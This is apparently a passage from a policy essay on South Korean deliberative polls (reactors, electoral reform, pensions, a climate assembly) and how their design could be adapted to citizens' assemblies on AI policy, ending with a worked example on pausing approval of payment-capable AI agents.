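A different problem arose in the deliberation on spent nuclear fuel, where many of the strongest opponents of nuclear power refused to take part. The government appointed a committee of supposedly neutral members, as it had in 2017, but anti-nuclear groups objected that it excluded them and the affected residents. The committee's chair resigned in June 2020, saying that a process without those groups could not succeed.

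The local panel on storage at Wolsong, drawn from the city of Gyeongju, also left out the neighbouring district of Buk-gu in Ulsan, parts of which are closer to the plant than much of Gyeongju is. Buk-gu residents organised their own vote, in which 94.8% of about 50,000 voters opposed the storage. Few supporters are likely to have voted in a poll organised by opponents, so the result is weak evidence of opinion across the district, but it shows how many people rejected a decision made without them. The government followed the local panel's advice within weeks, without the losing side's consent. Activists had been criticised for joining the 2017 process, which may have made a boycott more attractive.

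Opinion moved much further in the electoral reform poll than it had over the reactors. The National Assembly commissioned the poll after its members debated for three days without agreeing. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* (2023) describes a random sample, matched to the public by region, sex, age and opinion, that met over parts of two weekends on live television. Support for filling more seats by proportional representation, which gives parties seats according to their share of the national vote, rose from 27% to 70%. The Speaker called the poll "an excellent guideline" and wanted a reform within weeks. The Assembly produced none, and before the 2024 election it cut the number of proportional seats from 47 to 46 to make room for another constituency.

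The pension deliberation had a partial effect. A group of 36 people representing workers, employers, pensioners and others first reduced the choices to two packages. One would have raised contributions from 9% to 13% of income and the target pension from 40% to 50% of average earnings. The other would have raised contributions to 12% and left the target at 40%. Participants initially leaned towards the second package but came to prefer the first. The parties could not agree on a law before the parliamentary term ended in May 2024. In March 2025 the new parliament set contributions at 13%, as the citizens had favoured, but raised the target pension only to 43%.

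### When governments followed the advice

Moon and Won both promised to respect the result, so a promise was not enough. The size of the majority doesn't explain the difference either, since the majority for more proportional seats was much larger than the one for the reactors.

The cost of following the advice seems to matter more. Moon and Won both chose the option that avoided compensating an investor or contractors, but citizens had recommended that option only in Moon's case. The storage at Wolsong was also something KHNP already wanted, because the plant was running out of room for spent fuel. On this evidence it is hard to say how Moon would have responded to a vote for cancellation, though he had campaigned for cancellation.

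Whether advice is followed also depends on who has to act. A president or governor can settle a single project by order. Electoral reform and pensions, however, needed a majority in parliament, whose members had a direct interest in the electoral rules under which they had won their seats. The Speaker was enthusiastic but could not commit the parties. Organisers would do well to get a commitment beforehand from everyone whose vote will be needed.

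No government in these five cases clearly took on a large burden because citizens had advised it to, though five cases are too few to establish a rule.

### A permanent assembly on climate

In April 2026 South Korea amended its climate law to create a permanent Climate Citizens' Assembly under the national climate commission, with effect from October. Unlike the 2017 committee, which had no such basis in statute, the assembly does not depend on a politician deciding to call it.

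Lee Tae-hyung (2026), in *South Korea to establish 'Climate Citizens' Assembly' under national climate body*, describes the draft decree that the climate ministry published in June. The assembly would have 100 to 300 members, working in subcommittees. Young people would receive more seats than their share of the population, because they will live with the consequences in 2050. The Shin-Kori committee had refused to give local residents extra weight. The climate commission would consider the assembly's proposals and pass those it adopted to the responsible agencies, which would have three months to report how they had used them.

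The first members met on 16 May, before the amended law took effect. There were 200 of them, according to *The citizens' assembly that is here to stay*, an article by the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie whose text is labelled as AI-generated. According to the article, 20 of the members, also chosen by lot, picked the subjects from 690 suggestions: companies' emissions, single-use products, and climate education and participation. Anyone can propose further subjects on a permanent website (Lee Tae-hyung, 2026, *Presidential climate body opens public agenda submissions for Citizens' Climate Assembly*).

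Letting citizens set the agenda addresses one of the main complaints about the 2017 deliberation. But the three subjects do not include nuclear power, which the government took to a separate panel the same autumn.

The assembly's powers remain advisory. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook attended its fifth debate in August and promised to reflect the results in policy, according to 이데일리's *한성숙 총리 "기후정책에 시민 논의 적극 반영"* (2026). But under the draft decree, agencies would answer to the climate commission and would have no stated duty to explain themselves to the assembly or the public. The assembly's first recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

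## Which parts of the design would work for AI policy?

No prominent proposal for an AI assembly uses the 2017 process as its template, so any comparison is analysis, not an established position. The closest is a newspaper column by the South Korean lawmaker Kim Jong-min, *국가의 일, 시민의 일* (2026). Kim argues that the minority accepted the Shin-Kori result because the procedure was careful, and that the country needs this kind of agreement for the big decisions of the AI era. He doesn't design an AI assembly or say what it would decide.

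*Democratising AI* (2023) had already recommended putting AI policy to randomly chosen citizens, to avoid the self-selection of open consultations. Because AI affects people in many countries, the sample could come from a whole region or even the world. Organisers have since tried several versions of the idea.

### South Korea's deliberation on AI

In September 2026 the South Korean government launched a deliberation on AI, with a design very different from the 2017 one. The subject was the "basic society", a programme under which the state and society share responsibility for everyone's basic livelihood. According to Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026), pollsters recruited 200 people aged 15 and over by dialling random phone numbers, and the panel would study for ten days before meeting on 19 and 20 September.

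Organisers called the approach "agenda-forming", meaning participants would identify policies themselves instead of choosing between two sides. Their subjects included income security, jobs and how to pay for new services. *AI·상생·일자리…올해 '숙의공론화' 안건으로 선정* (정, 2026) also lists universal access to AI. In October, 20 panel members were to join 20 experts and turn the ideas into a proposal, due in early November. The government plans to finalise its recommendations by the end of the year, so it is too early to tell whether the exercise has changed any policy.

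Half the places went to people aged 15 to 34, roughly double their share of the population, because they will live longest with the consequences. This is reasonable for a panel meant to collect ideas, but organisers would have to reweight any percentages from it before using them to describe the country.

A more serious weakness is that the organiser had a stake in the answer. The Committee for Basic Society ran the deliberation, and the interior ministry's draft regulation makes the president its chair and gives it the job of planning the move to a basic society. The panel's question was "what a basic society should look like in the AI era", which assumes that there should be one. The nine members of the 2017 committee had no such stake.

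The government had also chosen its direction early. In June, Digital Today reported that the government would write an "AI Basic Society Plan for All" within the year. In 경기연구원's *경기도민 10명 중 7명 “AI가 일자리 줄일 것”* (2026), a survey two months later of 4,700 residents of the province around Seoul, only 5.4% knew what "AI basic society" meant. After an explanation, 66.8% agreed that it was necessary, but agreeing with a policy one has just heard of is weak support. The public could submit proposals until 30 November, several weeks after the panel's own proposal was due. All this left citizens little room to reject the policy itself, though it doesn't prove that the government will ignore what they say.

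### Deliberations elsewhere

In 2023, Meta commissioned one of the first large deliberative polls on AI, working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Meta later held a second forum, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

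A company can apply such advice directly to its own products in several countries at once, which no government can do. But the company picks the questions, and it is unlikely to ask whether it should release the product. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that competition and profit could override the concerns of ordinary people. The same pressures could affect a poll that a company commissions about itself.

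*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels with a much narrower subject: an AI system that would distribute electricity during brownouts, when there is too little power for everyone. The organisers used speculative fiction and generative AI tools to help residents picture the system. Like Shin-Kori, the subject was a single, concrete system, and residents need no computer science to have a view on who should lose power first. However, the jury was a test of the method as a form of AI ethics, so it offers little evidence about how a government would treat the advice.

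Switzerland has tried the broader approach. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports on a November 2025 assembly that considered what role AI should play in society, and on a survey of 734 residents of the French-speaking region.

Taiwan is a more encouraging example of official follow-up. In March 2024, when Audrey Tang was digital minister, about 450 citizens met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to impersonate celebrities. That summer parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Few people defend fraud, so this was an easier case than one in which large groups stand to lose. Tang favours methods that look for proposals acceptable to groups that usually disagree, rather than methods that measure which side is larger. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*,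 points out that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular AI rules.

### Which questions suit citizens

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that an assembly might receive: saying what society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing a response to an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. Xiyue would give citizens only the first and last tasks, on values and review. Diagnosis needs specialists who can work fast, and sharing the details widely could be dangerous. Officials must act at once in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers beforehand.

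This division of labour is sensible, and Shin-Kori mostly fits it, since the participants did not have to carry out technical inspections. But the case also shows that values and facts are hard to separate, because whether a person accepts a risk depends partly on how large they think it is. Participants in Cheonan ran into this problem over cancer rates. An AI assembly would face it over, for example, the probability that a model helps someone make a weapon. The assembly couldn't settle that probability, but it could say what should happen if it is high, low or unknown.

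### What a government can control

Moon could halt Shin-Kori 5 and 6 because a state company was building them in South Korea. Private companies build most AI systems, often abroad, and people can use them over the internet. If a national panel voted to stop "advanced AI", its government could not carry out the recommendation.

The 2017 design still works for decisions that belong to one government, such as what its hospitals may buy, which systems need a licence, or where a company may build a data centre. Wider decisions need a process that involves more than one country. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several models. One is to hold local dialogues that follow a common framework and feed into a global report. Another is to pay existing assemblies to take on AI topics. For example, a standing climate assembly could consider AI's environmental effects. South Korea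 now has a permanent assembly that could take on such topics. A global panel would represent the people affected better than any national one, but no single government would have to respond to it.

The cost of a pause in AI would also depend on what other countries do. KHNP could estimate the cost of waiting in advance, and no other country could build the same two reactors in the meantime. If one country pauses an AI system while rivals keep selling theirs, its companies lose business and its citizens still face much of the risk. If the rivals pause too, its companies lose less and its citizens are better protected. A yes-or-no question about a pause leaves out this difference. The Korean committee asked people to imagine each outcome in turn, and a deliberation on AI could similarly ask about a pause twice, once assuming that other countries join and once assuming that they don't.

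### More than two options and two sides

In the headline of an October column in the newspaper Pressian, *선택지만 누르면 공론조사 끝?*, 이병덕 (2026) asked whether a Korean deliberative poll is over once people have pressed an option. He runs a facilitation company, so he has a professional interest in richer discussion, but his complaint has some force because the votes on the reactors and on pensions left little room for compromise.

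이병덕 recommends a very different example, the Mont Fleur scenarios in South Africa. Over three workshops in 1991 and 1992, 22 people from hostile camps described four possible futures for the country, from a white government that ignored reality to a slow recovery in which everyone rose together. This approach suits AI in one respect, because people who disagree about what will happen can still discuss what to do in each case. But the 22 participants were mostly influential figures, and one became finance minister. Citizens drawn by lot don't have that power, so a government would still need a definite recommendation from them. The organiser also took money from a German foundation because each camp would have distrusted South African funding. AI assemblies have a similar reason to refuse money from AI companies.

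An open agenda leaves people less time for each part of the subject, and it lets a government pick the proposals it already liked. As a workable compromise, the government could name the decision it has to make, while citizens write the conditions and add options.

The two-sided format would need more change. In the reactor debate, the nuclear industry and the anti-nuclear groups were real coalitions with opposite aims. Experts on AI don't divide into two sides like this. Someone who fears that AI could escape human control may want to limit the most powerful models but care little about biased hiring software, and a civil-rights lawyer may have the opposite priorities. A third expert may worry most that strict rules will leave a few large companies in charge. Putting the first two on one team would hide a disagreement that participants need to hear.

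Some of the 2017 rules would still help. Opponents should see each other's texts before publication, have a right of reply, and appear in random order. But the organisers should invite several speakers on each disputed point instead of two teams, and publish who employs and funds them. Disclosure matters more for AI than it did for reactors, because many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that sell them.

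### Evidence that goes out of date

The design of the reactors did not change while citizens studied it, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a sourcebook on AI could be out of date by the final vote. Organizers could date every claim about what AI can do, issue a correction before the last session, and ask participants for advice that depends on measurable results rather than on the current model. This would be better than speeding up the deliberation, since the Korean participants already had too little time with their sourcebook.

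Organisers might also consider rerunning the debate with simulated citizens whenever the facts change. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Shin-Kori case in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. For each of six language models, they built 498 agents from records of the first phone survey, giving each agent a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents stated their view, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

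The AI agents were poor substitutes for the real panel. Of the real panelists who took a side at the start, 57% favoured resuming construction, while the figure for the agents ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. After the debate, most agents favoured stopping under all six models, whereas 59.2% of the real panel favoured resuming. The debate seemed to matter little, because agents that saw only their own earlier remarks ended within nine points of those that had talked to one another. The models could state the real outcome when asked directly, but disguising the plant's name didn't bring any model's results much closer to that outcome.

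The simulation left out the Korean process's expert question periods and moderators, but that can't explain why the agents were wrong before the debate began. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using such agents to collect arguments for people to examine. An editor could use them to look for gaps in a sourcebook, though the researchers couldn't check whether the arguments matched those that real citizens would raise.

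### A worked example

Suppose a country's law requires a regulator to approve AI agents before companies sell them. The government is unsure whether to pause approvals for one class of agents, those that can spend money or sign contracts without asking the user to confirm each transaction. The definition of this class describes what the agents do and names no model or company, so it will still apply to next year's products.

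The question could read: "For the next 12 months, should the regulator approve these agents under the current rules, approve them only if they meet this panel's conditions, or approve no new ones?"

The organisers would interview about 10,000 people and draw 600 from those willing to take part, matched to the population by region, sex, age, education and use of AI. The Korean committee also matched on initial opinion, but that would work less well here because many people will have no real opinion about a product they have never encountered. A control group of another 600 would answer the same surveys.

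An independent editor writes the briefing sourcebook. For each disputed claim, it lists the evidence, the assumptions behind each estimate and the names of the experts who disagree. Companies that want approval must give the regulator their test results, including failures, and the regulator publishes a summary. Disabled people who rely on AI agents and people who have lost money to fraud also testify.

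| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Government publishes the question and its commitment; interviews and draw |
| 5–8 | Participants study the sourcebook and send in questions |
| 9 | First weekend: they hear the evidence and draft conditions |
| 10 | Regulator reports which conditions it can test; editor corrects the sourcebook |
| 11 | Second weekend: they revise the conditions and vote in private |
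| 13 | Organisers publish the results |
| 21 | Deadline for the government's reply |

The timetable gives much of the meeting time to the conditions because deliberation could add most there. Among people with a view, the share in favor of resuming construction hardly changed over the three-day meeting in Cheonan, going from 59.3% to 59.2%.

**Final survey.** With three options, the one that most people rank first can still lose to another option head to head. Suppose 40% of participants prefer the present rules, 25% prefer conditions and 35% prefer a pause. If the largest group wins, approvals continue as before. But if conditions are everyone else's second choice, they beat the present rules by 60% to 40% and a pause by 65% to 35%. The survey should therefore ask people to compare each pair of options. A middle option has a built-in advantage in these comparisons, which is a good reason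 for the citizens to write it themselves.

Participants answer twice, once assuming that the country's main trading partners pause and once assuming that they don't. They also state what would change their minds, such as an independent test finding fewer than one unauthorised payment in 100,000. With 600 people, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so an option would need more than 54% against each rival to count as a clear winner.

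*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sketches a comparable process, in which 100 British citizens spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion and the government promises to respond publicly to the key recommendations. The Korean record suggests asking for a stronger commitment. Before citizens are selected by lot, the minister and the regulator should both promise to adopt a clear result or explain to parliament, point by point, why they will not. If the result would need a new law, party leaders should promise a vote by a fixed date.

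Even a well-run version could fail. Companies might rush to get approval before the vote, unless the government holds every application it receives after the announcement. They might also add one confirmation a day to their agents and argue that the agents no longer belong to the class. If customers can use a foreign service, a pause would mainly hurt domestic sellers. Suppose 58% favour a pause if other countries join but only 45% if they don't. The government would then have good grounds to negotiate a joint pause, but not to begin one alone.

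The conditions are the hardest part to get right. A limit on unauthorised payments can remain useful through several generations of models, because the regulator can test each new model against it. But thousands of agents that each pass the test could still push up prices together, or make people careless about their money. When the panel meets, there may be no known way to measure those harms, and a test that leaves them out would let the regulator approve agents that the citizens would have refused.
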